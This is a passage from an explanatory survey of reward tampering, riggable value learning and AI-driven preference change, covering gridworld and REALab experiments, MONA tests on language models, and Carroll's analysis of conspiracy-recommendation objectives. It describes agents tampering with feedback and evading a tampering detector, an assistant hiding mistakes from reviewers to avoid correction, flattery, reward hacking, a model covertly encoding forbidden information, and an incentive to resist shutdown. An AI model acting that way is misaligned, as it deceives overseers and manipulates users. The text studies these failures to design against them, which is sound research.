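*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* illustrates this with a ghost. When the parents answer independently, the child can't distinguish its situation from one in which a ghost has already chosen the child's career and will possess whichever parent the child asks, because each parent gives each answer with the same probability in both cases. In the ghost story, though, the ghost's choice determines the right career, and asking either parent reveals it.

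The equivalent process may involve a very strange world or goal. For the chess game, we can imagine a world where the colour the agent should want to win is already fixed, and pressing the button reverses how the coin lands. The agent would then sensibly be choosing the side from which its fixed goal is easier to achieve, but no real coin depends on a button in this way. Armstrong and colleagues also construct an equivalent for the career example that keeps the four original combinations of answers. In it, if both parents would say banker, the right reward function is one and a half times the banker's minus half the doctor's. The averages come out correctly, but nobody meant the child to pursue that reward function. The theorem therefore doesn't make the chess agent's behaviour any more acceptable.

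An unriggable process that is influenceable can become riggable when the agent learns something true. Suppose the parents answer independently, and the child reads its mother's diary and becomes 90% sure that she will say banker. Asking her is now worth $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 1 = 9.1$, while asking the father is still worth 5.5, so the process is now riggable. If the ghost had kept a diary, reading it would have changed the expected answer from both parents equally, and the child would still have had no reason to prefer asking one of them.

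### The career gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example on a four-by-three grid. Money, worth 10 to a banker, is one square north of the agent's starting position, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, is one square south. The father is one square west and the mother is two squares east. Each step lowers the reward by 0.1. Until it asks a parent, the agent gives each career a probability of one half.

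The experiment compared this standard agent with one whose target was the answer the mother would have given if the agent had gone straight to her, which makes the learning uninfluenceable. It treated her answer as correct. Both agents learned by Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates from experience how much reward will follow each action in each situation, and each set-up ran 1,000 times.

| What the parents will say | What the standard agent learns to do | Reward by its own count | True reward | Reward of the comparison agent |
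|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, either equally likely | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother always says banker, the comparison agent walks straight to the money. The standard agent also gets there, but takes five steps instead of one, because its reward function becomes the banker's only after it hears her. Going straight to the money would have been better under both reward functions.

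When both parents always say doctor, asking the father and then fetching the stethoscope would earn 0.7. If the agent never asks, its reward function remains half banker and half doctor, and the money is worth $0.5 \times 10 - 0.1 = 4.9$. Like the agent that avoids hearing "cake", the trained agent takes the money without asking, although it would have learned from either parent that the money is worth nothing.

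With independent answers, the agent asks the father because he is closer. By its own count it earns 9.7 when he says banker and 0.7 when he says doctor, an average of 5.2. But when the parents disagree, it fetches the wrong item and really earns −0.3. Its true average over the four combinations of answers is

$$\frac{9.7 - 0.3 - 0.3 + 0.7}{4} = 2.45.$$

The last figure depends on treating the mother as the authority. If the father's answer had been the correct one, the standard agent would really have earned 5.2. The failure to ask does not depend on which parent is the authority, because both would have given the same answer in that run.

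The runs also show that an agent can behave this way without reasoning about its future values. Nobody programmed the agent to avoid its parents. Q-learning raised its estimate for every action that led to a high score, even when that score was calculated with a reward function the agent had kept by not asking. This can happen whenever an action is reinforced by rewards that come after the action could have changed the reward function.

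### Testing Dewey's value learner

Dewey's value learner has the form that Armstrong and colleagues study. Whether it is riggable depends on the rule for $P(U \mid h)$, not on the formula alone. *Value learners & wireheading* reports Dewey's point that the agent can't deliberately make a utility function more probable if this rule is well behaved. The post adds that updates from people whom the agent can influence pose a risk. It proposes asking whether such an agent would expect to gain from a magic button that rewrote human brains.

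Alice's meal-planning assistant shows how the rule can fail. When it praised salad-eaters just before she chose, but kept its old human model, its average probability that she is health-minded rose from 0.5 to about 0.68. Suppose the assistant can predict this effect and still updates in the same way. If its plans always score 10 when she cares about health and 4 when she cares about taste, praise raises its expected score from 7 to about 8.1. The learning process is therefore riggable, and the assistant would praise salad-eaters even if doing so lowered its reward by up to about a point.

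The problem arises because the assistant predicts Alice's choice with one model and interprets it with another. If it used the predictive model for both, it would know that a salad chosen after praise is no evidence about her values. Its probability would stay at 0.5, and it would gain nothing by flattering her. An agent that holds probabilities over environments and utility functions together, and updates them all by Bayes' rule, is therefore uninfluenceable according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs can still be wrong. If the assistant wrongly believed that praise had no effect on Alice, it would have no reason to flatter her, but any praise it happened to give would mislead it.

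Assistance games also pass the test, since the person's reward parameter is fixed before the agent acts. A commenter on *Uninfluenceable agents* imagines optimists about value learning replying that of course the starting state should determine what the agent learns. That reply is fair if the designers have such a starting fact and the agent's rule tracks it, but plausible rules often don't. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an agent that meets two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. Suppose its rule is to work out which guard is truthful and, once it is certain, follow that guard's answer. If it expects an inconvenient answer, it can avoid becoming certain, so the rule is riggable. A cruder rule, to ask one guard at random straight away and do what he says, is uninfluenceable, even though it follows the liar half the time. An agent with an uninfluenceable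 rule learns about something real, but that may not be what it should be learning about.

An uninfluenceable learning process also doesn't protect the person from manipulation. A critical reply to the same post considers an agent whose reward function is certain from the start and depends on how much its human teacher smiles. The agent has nothing left to learn, so its actions can't influence what it learns, but it has a strong incentive to give the teacher drugs that make her smile. The reply concludes that the theory is probably a dead end unless it separates the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment. That seems too harsh on the definitions, because rigging a goal and manipulating a person to satisfy a fixed goal are separate faults, and an agent can have one without the other. Still, if the goal is Alice's future satisfaction, an assistant with an uninfluenceable learning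 process can change what satisfies her without changing the goal.

### Goals that people can change later

A small addition to a design can let an agent rig its learning. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that controls access to the private part of a forum and gets a reward for admitting users who know the password. The bot can't rig anything if it only checks what users type or sends a standard request for the password. Once it can write its own messages, it can get more reward by including the password in the request.

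Developers usually want people to be able to correct a system while it is running. Armstrong and colleagues give this as a main advantage of keeping a person involved, who can repair a faulty reward function when the agent finds a way to exploit it. But they concede that a learning process which people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". People decide what to change based on what they have seen, which depends partly on the agent.

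Suppose the developers of Alice's assistant will review it after a month and replace its reward function if they find a problem. Over the following year, the current function would give it a total reward of 10, and the replacement would give it 1. If it works openly, the developers have a 60% chance of finding a problem, and its expected reward is $0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 1 = 4.6$. If it hides its mistakes, the chance falls to 10% and its expected reward rises to 9.1, so a review meant to correct the assistant gives it a reason to hide its mistakes.

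Designers could avoid this by settling the target in advance, but then they have to define it precisely. Even for the career example, they would have to specify what counts as a parent and what counts as asking one. Armstrong and colleagues leave that problem open. Designers probably also couldn't list beforehand every mistake they would later want to correct, which is why they wanted people involved.

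The difficulty is most serious when an agent's training or planning counts rewards received after the correction. If the assistant's horizon ended at the monthly review, it would gain nothing by hiding its mistakes to keep its present function. The size of the gain matters too. In the salad example, flattery moved the average probability by about 0.18 between functions whose scores differ by 6, so the assistant gained about 1.1. If praise could move the probability by only 0.01, the assistant would gain 0.06, and even a slight penalty for flattering Alice would outweigh that gain. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and to modify while they run.

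## Designs that remove the reason to influence feedback

An agent penalized for flattering Alice can avoid the penalty by not flattering her or by flattering her undetected, and training reinforces whichever scores higher. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, saw this in a simulated world where an agent could physically alter the record of its reward. Their detector caught every episode of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned to alter the record a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so undetected.

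Detectors also raise false alarms. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) looks for language models that exploit RLHF to reinforce their own biases. Its method checks whether a model's responses fall into two clusters and whether the biased cluster gets higher rewards. It has a false positive rate of 56%.

The alternative is to give the agent an objective under which it gains nothing by influencing the feedback. Designers then don't have to recognise every form of influence, and the protection doesn't depend on the agent being too weak to find a new one. This matters most for very capable agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an agent which plans to maximise reward, and could overwrite its own reward, would gain by stopping people from switching it off and by hiding its plans until it could stop them. A detector is still useful with such a design, for example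 when deciding whether to release a trained system.

### Causal influence diagrams

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) compares designs of this kind using causal influence diagrams. These diagrams have nodes for the agent's decisions, its rewards and other relevant variables, with arrows from causes to effects. The agent can gain by changing a variable only if that variable lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. When Alice's ratings are the reward, arrows run from the meal plan to her beliefs about salt, then to her rating, and then to the reward, so the assistant may gain by changing her beliefs. If a laboratory measured the salt in each dinner and that measurement set the reward, her beliefs would no longer lie on such a path.

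*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) tests whether an agent has a reason to influence something by asking whether the agent's choice would matter to its reward if it could set that thing separately from the other effects of its action. If the arrows in the diagram are right and no path leads from the thing to the reward, the choice would not matter. A path shows only that it might, because the effect along the path could be zero. When every path runs through the agent's own later actions, as with an answer that the agent uses to decide what to build, the agent can gain only by making that thing more informative.

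### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues' main example is a small grid where an agent can push one diamond and two rocks into a goal area. The developers want only the diamond there. At each step the agent receives

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

Two squares of the grid hold the settings $\theta$, which are each 1 or −1, and stepping on either square flips its setting. The settings start the wrong way round, at 1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. A person stands on another square and corrects both settings when the agent steps there. The direct route to the objects crosses her square, but the agent can walk around her.

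Reward tampering means inappropriately influencing the process that produces the agent's reward. Stepping on a settings square is the simplest kind, since it changes the reward function directly. Walking around the person is feedback tampering, which interferes with the information that trains or corrects the reward function.

A standard agent maximises the reward it will actually receive, which depends on the settings in force at the time, so it gains by changing those settings. The table shows what an optimal standard agent and four other designs would do. The rewards are per step once the agent has finished pushing, assuming it can reach every object it aims for.

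| Agent | Behaviour | Reward by its own count | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both settings to 1 and pushes in everything | 3 | −1 |
| Uses its current reward function and protects it | Avoids the person and the settings, and pushes in both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Uses its current reward function and ignores future changes | Crosses the person's square on its way, then pushes in the diamond | 1 | 1 |
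| Bayesian learner | Goes to the person first, then pushes in the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Counterfactual learner | Predicts the person's correction and pushes in the diamond | 1 | 1 |

### Scoring the future with today's reward function

At step $k$, the second and third agents in the table maximise

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \theta_k) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \theta_t),$$

where $S_t$ is the state of the grid at step $t$. Flipping the diamond setting no longer helps, because the agent would still count the diamond as −1 when it made its plan.

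When the settings change, the agent's goal changes with them. It might push rocks into the goal area for a while and then push them out again. A protective agent foresees that it would remove its own rocks after a correction, so it avoids the person, much as the agent in Armstrong's cake example avoided asking which goal was right. An indifferent agent plans as though it would pursue its present goal forever. It takes the direct route towards the rocks, crosses the person's square, has its settings corrected and goes for the diamond instead.

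Everitt and colleagues prove that a protective agent's only possible reason to influence its reward function is to preserve it, given three assumptions. First, nothing else in the world responds directly to the reward function. If other agents could read it, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate. Second, the reward function carries no information about how the world works. If the person's reaction to a changed setting would reveal something useful, the agent might change the setting to observe her reaction. Third, the score depends on the state of the world and not on which reward function is in use. A function that deducted points whenever anyone had altered it would break this assumption and give the agent another reason to guard it.

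An indifferent agent needs only the first and third assumptions, and under them it has no reason to influence its reward function. It could still change the function by accident, because it would step on a settings square that lay on its direct route and flip the setting. If the person stood in a far corner, it would push in the rocks without ever visiting her. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice of design depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let people change it.

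### Learning the intended reward function

Like the agent in an assistance game, a direct Bayesian learner treats the right settings as fixed but unknown, and the person's correction as evidence about them. Nothing it does can change the right settings, so its learning is uninfluenceable. If it knows that the person is trustworthy, it goes to her as soon as it can. It would ignore a second source of corrections if it knew that source was unreliable.

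The assumptions are similar, but they now apply to the evidence. It must not directly affect anything else, must be informative only about the intended reward function, and must not itself count towards the reward. The agent can then gain only by making the evidence more informative about what the person wants. If her reactions also revealed where more diamonds were buried, the agent might provoke reactions that taught it nothing about her wishes.

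As with Dewey's value learner, the designers have to supply the rule for what counts as evidence, because the agent never observes the intended reward and can't learn the rule from experience. Suppose the agent starts out 90% sure that rocks are right, and the person tells it to collect diamonds. If the designers have specified that she is right 95% of the time, the probability of diamonds rises to

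$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.95}{0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 0.68,$$

and the agent goes for the diamond. If they have specified that she answers at random, the probability stays at 0.1, and the agent pushes in the rocks despite a correct instruction.

The remaining incentive to gather information is often useful, because it leads the agent to ask. But Everitt and colleagues warn that it could also lead an agent to interrogate someone by force. Suppose Alice's assistant must start on the desk or the bookcase today, and she says she would rather not decide yet. Guessing is still worth 0 on average, and pressing her until she answers is worth 10, minus any penalty for pressing her under the assistant's candidate reward functions. If that penalty is less than 10, the assistant will press her, even though uninfluenceable learning stops it from gaining by steering her answer.

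### What people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues explain counterfactual reward learning with the example of an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function that somebody put in an envelope an hour ago can't influence its goal. If it is told to maximise whatever function the envelope will contain an hour from now, it can write that function itself. Counterfactual reward learning instead tells the agent to maximise the function that the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but it couldn't learn from that note what people would have written without it.

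The same method makes any learning process $\rho$ uninfluenceable. The designers choose a fixed safe policy $\pi$ and define the right reward function in each possible environment $\mu$ by

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho).$$

For each environment, the agent works out which histories $h_n$ the safe policy would have produced, finds what the original process would have learned from each, and averages the results. Its real observations matter only as evidence about which environment it is in.

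Alice's assistant gained by praising salad-eaters because the choice she made after the praise shaped its goal. If its goal is instead the one it would have learned without praising anyone, its expected reward stays at 7 no matter what it says to her. Praise would only make that goal harder to work out.

In the grid, the safe policy is to go to the person and stay there. An agent that has learned how she makes corrections can predict that she would have set the reward for diamonds if it had followed that policy, so it goes for the diamond. Everitt and colleagues prove that, under the same three assumptions as for the protective agent, the only incentive this agent can have to influence its actual reward function is to learn more about the counterfactual one. Unlike the Bayesian learner, it observes people's corrections, so it can learn from experience how they come about.

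But it needs a causal model that can predict what the person would have done in a situation that never arose, and the model must hold in both the real and the imagined case. The design also depends heavily on the choice of safe policy. If the safe policy were to stand still at the start, the person would never have corrected the settings, so the agent would pursue rocks even after walking across her square and receiving a real correction. Alice's assistant could fail in the same way. If it served her peanuts and she had an allergic reaction, the developers might change its reward function to forbid peanuts. But under a safe policy of serving only rice, nobody would have discovered the allergy or forbidden peanuts, so the assistant would ignore the change.

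Everitt and colleagues suggest letting people replace the learning process and making the agent indifferent to whether they do. If the counterfactual rule caused problems, people could switch to one that returned the current reward function, and the agent would have no reason to resist.

### Leaving one path out of the score

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, show that several of these designs are versions of one method. The designers mark part of the world as delicate, meaning that it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. A person's political beliefs are an example. The agent then scores each action $a$ by

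$$\mathbb{E}\big[U(a, Z_{\bar a})\big],$$

where $U$ is the total reward and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the state the delicate part would have been in under a default action $\bar a$. Effects that reach the reward through the delicate part no longer count. If the delicate part is the reward function, holding it at its present value gives the indifferent agent, and predicting it under a safe policy gives the counterfactual learner.

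In their simplest test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way scores 1 and the short way scores 10, but a person is standing on the short way, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes her in and takes the short way. An agent that treats her position as delicate plans as if she would stay where she is whatever it does, so it calculates no benefit from pushing her and goes the long way. If she ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short way. The method removes the agent's incentive to push her in but doesn't give it one to prevent her from falling in.

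That limit matters for people's tastes. In a simulated recommendation service, Farquhar and colleagues assumed that users become more interested in whatever they see. Removing the incentive to change users' preferences slowed the drift in those preferences but didn't stop it, without much loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed people the same topics more often. The method is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that behaviour not aimed at changing it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues point out that earlier proposals, including counterfactual rewards, relied on the same condition without stating it. The method also has to predict how the delicate part would have behaved. Beyond a single step, experiments alone generally can't supply that prediction, so designers need a simulator or further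 assumptions.

An agent can also leave the reward function unchanged and give it misleading observations. In a second version of the grid, the reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's camera image, and the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to the lens. Everitt and colleagues discuss Hibbard's proposal to base the reward on the agent's own beliefs about where the diamonds are. An agent that has taped a picture to its lens can still correctly believe that the goal area is empty, just as an assistant that hides the salt content from Alice may correctly believe that the dinner is salty. The remedy works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes show whether the task is done.

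### Judging an action the agent didn't take

Decoupled approval doesn't need a causal model of the person and works with ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It takes one and asks a supervisor to judge the other. The supervisor scores how good the judged action would be in the long run, so training can treat each step separately.

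Suppose an agent is equally likely to work or to tamper with its feedback. The supervisor gives working a score of 1 and tampering a score of 0, but tampering adds 10 to the score recorded at that step. If the supervisor judges the action the agent took, working scores 1 and tampering scores 10, so training reinforces tampering. Under decoupled approval, the agent is equally likely to be tampering no matter which action the supervisor judges. Working then scores 6 on average and tampering scores 5, so working keeps its true advantage of 1.

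Uesato and colleagues prove this for policy gradient methods, which directly raise the probability of actions that score well. If $k$ is the judged action, $\delta(s,k)$ the true approval and $c$ the amount added by tampering, the expected update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big].$$

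Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. The last term splits into two factors because the agent draws the two actions independently. Its second factor is zero because the action probabilities always sum to one. Tampering therefore drops out of the average update, although it still adds noise.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score whichever action the supervisor judges. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, if the settings determined the approval scores, flipping the rock setting would raise the score for pushing rocks but not for pushing the diamond, so the guarantee would not apply. It also would not apply if an assistant persuaded Alice that flattery is good, because only her scores for flattery would rise. Suppose tampering adds 10 only when the judged action is also tampering, and the agent tampers with probability $p$. Tampering then scores $10p$ on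 average and working scores 1, so training still favours working as long as the agent tampers less than 10% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupled approval can often still work in such cases if tampering is rare enough.

The experiment used REALab, a three-dimensional simulated world in which the distance between two blocks stores the agent's feedback. The agent can push or throw the blocks. Its task is to collect small apples worth 1 each, then stand on a sensor that unlocks a door to a large apple worth 10. An episode counts as tampering if the stored feedback ever differs from the true feedback by more than 10. The approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards, and this network did not penalize tampering.

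| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Imitation of a trained agent, feedback out of reach | 8% | 14.0 |
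| True reward, out of reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes even though it could not affect its feedback, so the best decoupled agent tampered no more than one would expect by accident. Most of the improvement came from replacing long-run reward with approval of single steps. Agents trained on approval of their own actions didn't go looking for the blocks but threw any they came across. Decoupling removed most of that remaining tampering. The results average only two training runs per agent, though tampering rates varied by less than three percentage points between runs for all but the standard agents.

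The experiment is good evidence that decoupling works when the supervisor is accurate, but it didn't use human judges. A human judge would have to imagine the consequences of an action the agent never took, which is harder than judging what she has just seen.

### Tests on language models

Language models trained on a faulty reward show the same problem as the standard agent in the grid. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned a set of small safety gridworlds into text. Reinforcement learning raised the reward that the models observed but not a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. Larger models, prompts to explore and more precise credit for each action did not fix this. Çağatan and Zhao did not try the designs described here.

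Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested the simplest kind of separation. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, answered questions and then graded their own answers. When the grade was the reward, the models' grades for summaries exceeded their measured accuracy by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the models still graded themselves but an outside measure set the reward, the gap was about 0.55. Removing the incentive eliminated a large part of the inflation, and the rest was overconfidence that didn't depend on the incentive. However, this design needs an outside measure of quality, which nobody has for Alice's values.

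Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested MONA, a method closer to decoupled approval, on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. MONA reinforces each action only with its own immediate reward, which includes an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. In one task the model wrote test cases for a programming problem, received a score for their correctness, and then wrote a program that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced tests that were correct but trivially easy, such as tests that all had the same answer. The model's programs passed these tests but failed better ones that it had not seen. With MONA the recorded reward was lower, but the programs did better on the unseen tests. Both methods used the same scores, but only ordinary training reinforced easy tests for the reward they brought at the next step.

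A second task shows that the protection can easily fail. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in its wording, but with MONA it did not. Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the overseer's judgment with the result that a frozen copy of the model achieved from the rewritten text. They describe this as conceptually related to decoupled approval, since the model being trained no longer gains by coordinating with its own later actions. The model still learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen copy responded to that tone. To avoid this failure, the approval has to reflect whether a plan looks good to the overseer rather than how the plan turns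 out.

An overseer's foresight takes a lot of effort to provide, so developers would probably want to train a model to supply it. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this in a gridworld where an agent can cheat by blocking a camera to score twice. In the original data, the agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes after ordinary training and in none after MONA with exact approval. With learned approval the agent didn't cheat either, but it did the task properly in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% under exact approval. Heath's best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the low figure may mainly reflect too little training.

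Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but that it can still gain by influencing the approval of its current action. MONA therefore does not prevent a single flattering answer that Alice rates highly, and they advise combining MONA with better ways of judging individual answers.

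## When the AI changes what people want

A counterfactual learner and an agent in an assistance game both need a target that their actions can't change, and a person's wants may not be one. An assistant that Alice uses every day affects what she sees and does, which partly determines what she will want next year.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) collect evidence in *Constructive Alignment* that preferences change in this way. After choosing between two options, people often come to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, mainly when their first preference was weak. People plan to wait for a larger reward while both rewards are far off, then take the smaller one once it is within reach. They like a medical treatment better when they read its survival rate than when they read its death rate, although both give the same information. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking people what they want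 helps form the answer.

Some of this evidence is compatible with a fixed target. If hunger makes Alice impatient, a single utility function can include the effect of hunger, and a human model can treat the wording of a question as a source of error. A change that lasts and that she later endorses is harder to reconcile with a fixed target. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI should follow some changes in people's moral judgements and perhaps ignore others, such as those that occur because someone no longer weighs all the information she has. To tell them apart, developers need to know why the judgement changed. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalising a system doesn't avoid the problem, because an assistant that infers a user's current preferences still treats them as fixed.

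### A person with several reward functions

Carroll and colleagues extend the standard model of a decision problem so that the person's reward function can change. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, has a set of world states $S$, a set of actions $A$ for the AI system, and a set $\Theta$ of cognitive states the person might be in. Each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. At every step the world and the person change together, with probabilities

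$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

Here the agent may know $\theta$ perfectly, but its actions can change $\theta$, unlike in an assistance game, where $\theta$ stays fixed and the agent has to discover it. Each reward function also assigns a reward to any step, including steps the person experiences in a different cognitive state. For example, Alice can say today what she thinks of a dinner she would enjoy only after her tastes had changed.

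In the main example, an AI system decides at each step whether to show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Showing them makes him a believer for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. The two versions of Bob score the system's actions as follows.

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob before exposure | 10 | −100 |
| Bob after exposure | −100 | 100 |

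Suppose the system maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at each step. If it shows him the content at all $H$ steps, the first step scores −100 and each later one 100, for a total of $100H - 200$. If it never does, the total is $10H$. Leaving him alone gives the higher total over two steps (20 against 0), but influencing him gives the higher total over three steps (100 against 30) and at every longer horizon.

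Over thirty steps, the totals are 2,800 and 300. But the original Bob would score thirty steps of conspiracy content at −3,000, and the converted Bob would give the same score to thirty steps without it. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this, where no policy is best by both reward functions, normatively ambiguous.

If the original Bob thinks conversion is very bad, he could score it lower than −100. Over thirty steps, any score below −2,600 would stop the system from converting him. But the converted Bob could raise his own scores in reply, and neither version would have a reason to stop adjusting its scores.

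We also can't tell from the numbers which Bob is right. Carroll and colleagues use the same table for another example, in which Diana is tired and on the sofa while an AI trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. Diana scores a nudge at −100 when tired and at 100 when energised. Many people who side with the original Bob would side with the energised Diana, though others would call the nudge paternalistic. The two cases are mathematically identical, so no formula that uses only these numbers can both protect Bob and have the trainer nudge Diana.

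A single reward function that takes $\theta$ as an input would seem to restore the fixed target. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary decision process with one unchanging reward function can represent any chosen way of scoring whole histories. A value learner like Dewey's could therefore include utility functions that cover changes of preference. But someone still has to specify how to score a history in which Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist, or what would count as evidence about the right score.

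### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring such histories. In the table, $R_\theta(t)$ is the score of step $t$ under reward function $R_\theta$, and $\theta_0$ and $\theta_H$ are the person's states at the start and end. The third column assumes a horizon of at least three steps.

| Objective | What it rewards | What the system does to Bob | How it fails |
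|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$: each step as the person scores it at the time | Converts him | Changing people so that they give higher scores can pay |
| Final | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(t)$: every step as the person scores it at the end | Converts him, and would do so even over one step | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(t)$: every step as the person would have scored it at the start | Leaves him alone, or keeps him converted if he starts that way | It locks in the starting view and can still reward changing the person |
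| Natural-shift | $\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \text{inaction})\, R_\theta(t)$: each step as the person would have scored it if the system had done nothing | Leaves him alone | It gives no credit for better changes than those that would happen anyway, and can still reward harmful ones |
| Constrained | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave the person's development as it would be under inaction | Leaves him alone | It forbids helpful influence and often permits only inaction |
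| Myopic | $R_{\theta_t}(t)$: the current step alone | Leaves him alone, or keeps him converted if he starts that way | Influence that pays at once remains attractive, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}(t)$: every step by one chosen reward function | Depends on which Bob the designers choose | Somebody has to choose, and the objective can still reward moving the person away from $\theta^*$ |
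| Unanimous improvement | A policy that no version of the person scores below inaction | Leaves him alone | It often permits only inaction |

Several existing methods resemble these objectives. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks come close to real-time reward, since people click according to what they want at that moment. Fitting a reward model once and then optimising it for a long time is closer to initial reward. Carroll and colleagues liken RLHF for language models to final reward, because raters judge a response after it has affected them. These comparisons rely on simplifying assumptions, and the same method can resemble different objectives depending on what counts as a step.

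Maximizing real-time reward can lead a system to do something that every version of the person opposes. This reward may still seem the most natural choice, since it adds up how satisfied the person is at each moment. Suppose a woman ordinarily scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but once influenced, she scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both reward functions favor leaving her alone, which would earn 50 in real-time reward over ten steps. Influencing her for nine steps and stopping at the last earns $0 + 8 \times 20 + 25 = 185$, so the system does that instead. Armstrong's riggable agents similarly give up reward under every candidate function in order to choose which function counts.

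The calculation also assumes that a 20 from one version of her means the same as a 20 from another. Houlding faced the same problem when he averaged the utilities of possible states of mind. Final reward has it too, because it compares histories that end with different versions of her, and each version scores its own history. Initial and privileged reward avoid the problem by using one fixed reward function for every history, but they leave out what every other version of her thinks.

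Initial reward also has a problem if developers fit their reward model to Bob after his conversion, because the system will then work to keep him converted and will convert him again if he changes his mind. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because if the system has kept him converted, he will probably say he wants to stay that way.

### The reluctant poet

An AI can have a reason to change a person's preferences even when everything is scored by the person's initial ones. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he becomes a poet, he will come to dislike being one.

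Derek's initial reward function favors pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, which turns him into someone who hates being a poet. After that change, his reward function assigns −10 to each further step. His new dislike is a side effect of giving him what he originally wanted, and the assistant gains nothing from it. Natural-shift reward favors the same plan, because Derek would have kept his ambition if the assistant had done nothing. Myopic reward does too, because encouraging him scores well immediately. Real-time reward favors leaving him alone, because his later unhappiness counts against the plan.

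This is why Carroll and colleagues define influence incentives broadly. Let $\pi_0$ be the policy of always doing nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy $\pi^*$ that is best for it satisfies

$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi^*) \ne P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_0).$$

The definition covers side effects as well as changes that benefit the agent. Everitt's indifferent agent has no reason to alter its reward function, but the best policy for the current one may still change the person.

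The assistant may not be wrong to encourage Derek, since he knew that poetry might make him unhappy and wanted it anyway. Carroll and colleagues label the encouragement undesirable, but add that readers may object to such verdicts. Either way, the example shows that fixing the reward function at its initial value doesn't keep the person from changing.

### Help that every version of a person would accept

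Unanimous improvement, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, permits influence if nobody the person might become would object to it. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ when $R_\theta$ scores every step. A policy qualifies if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_0) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta.$$

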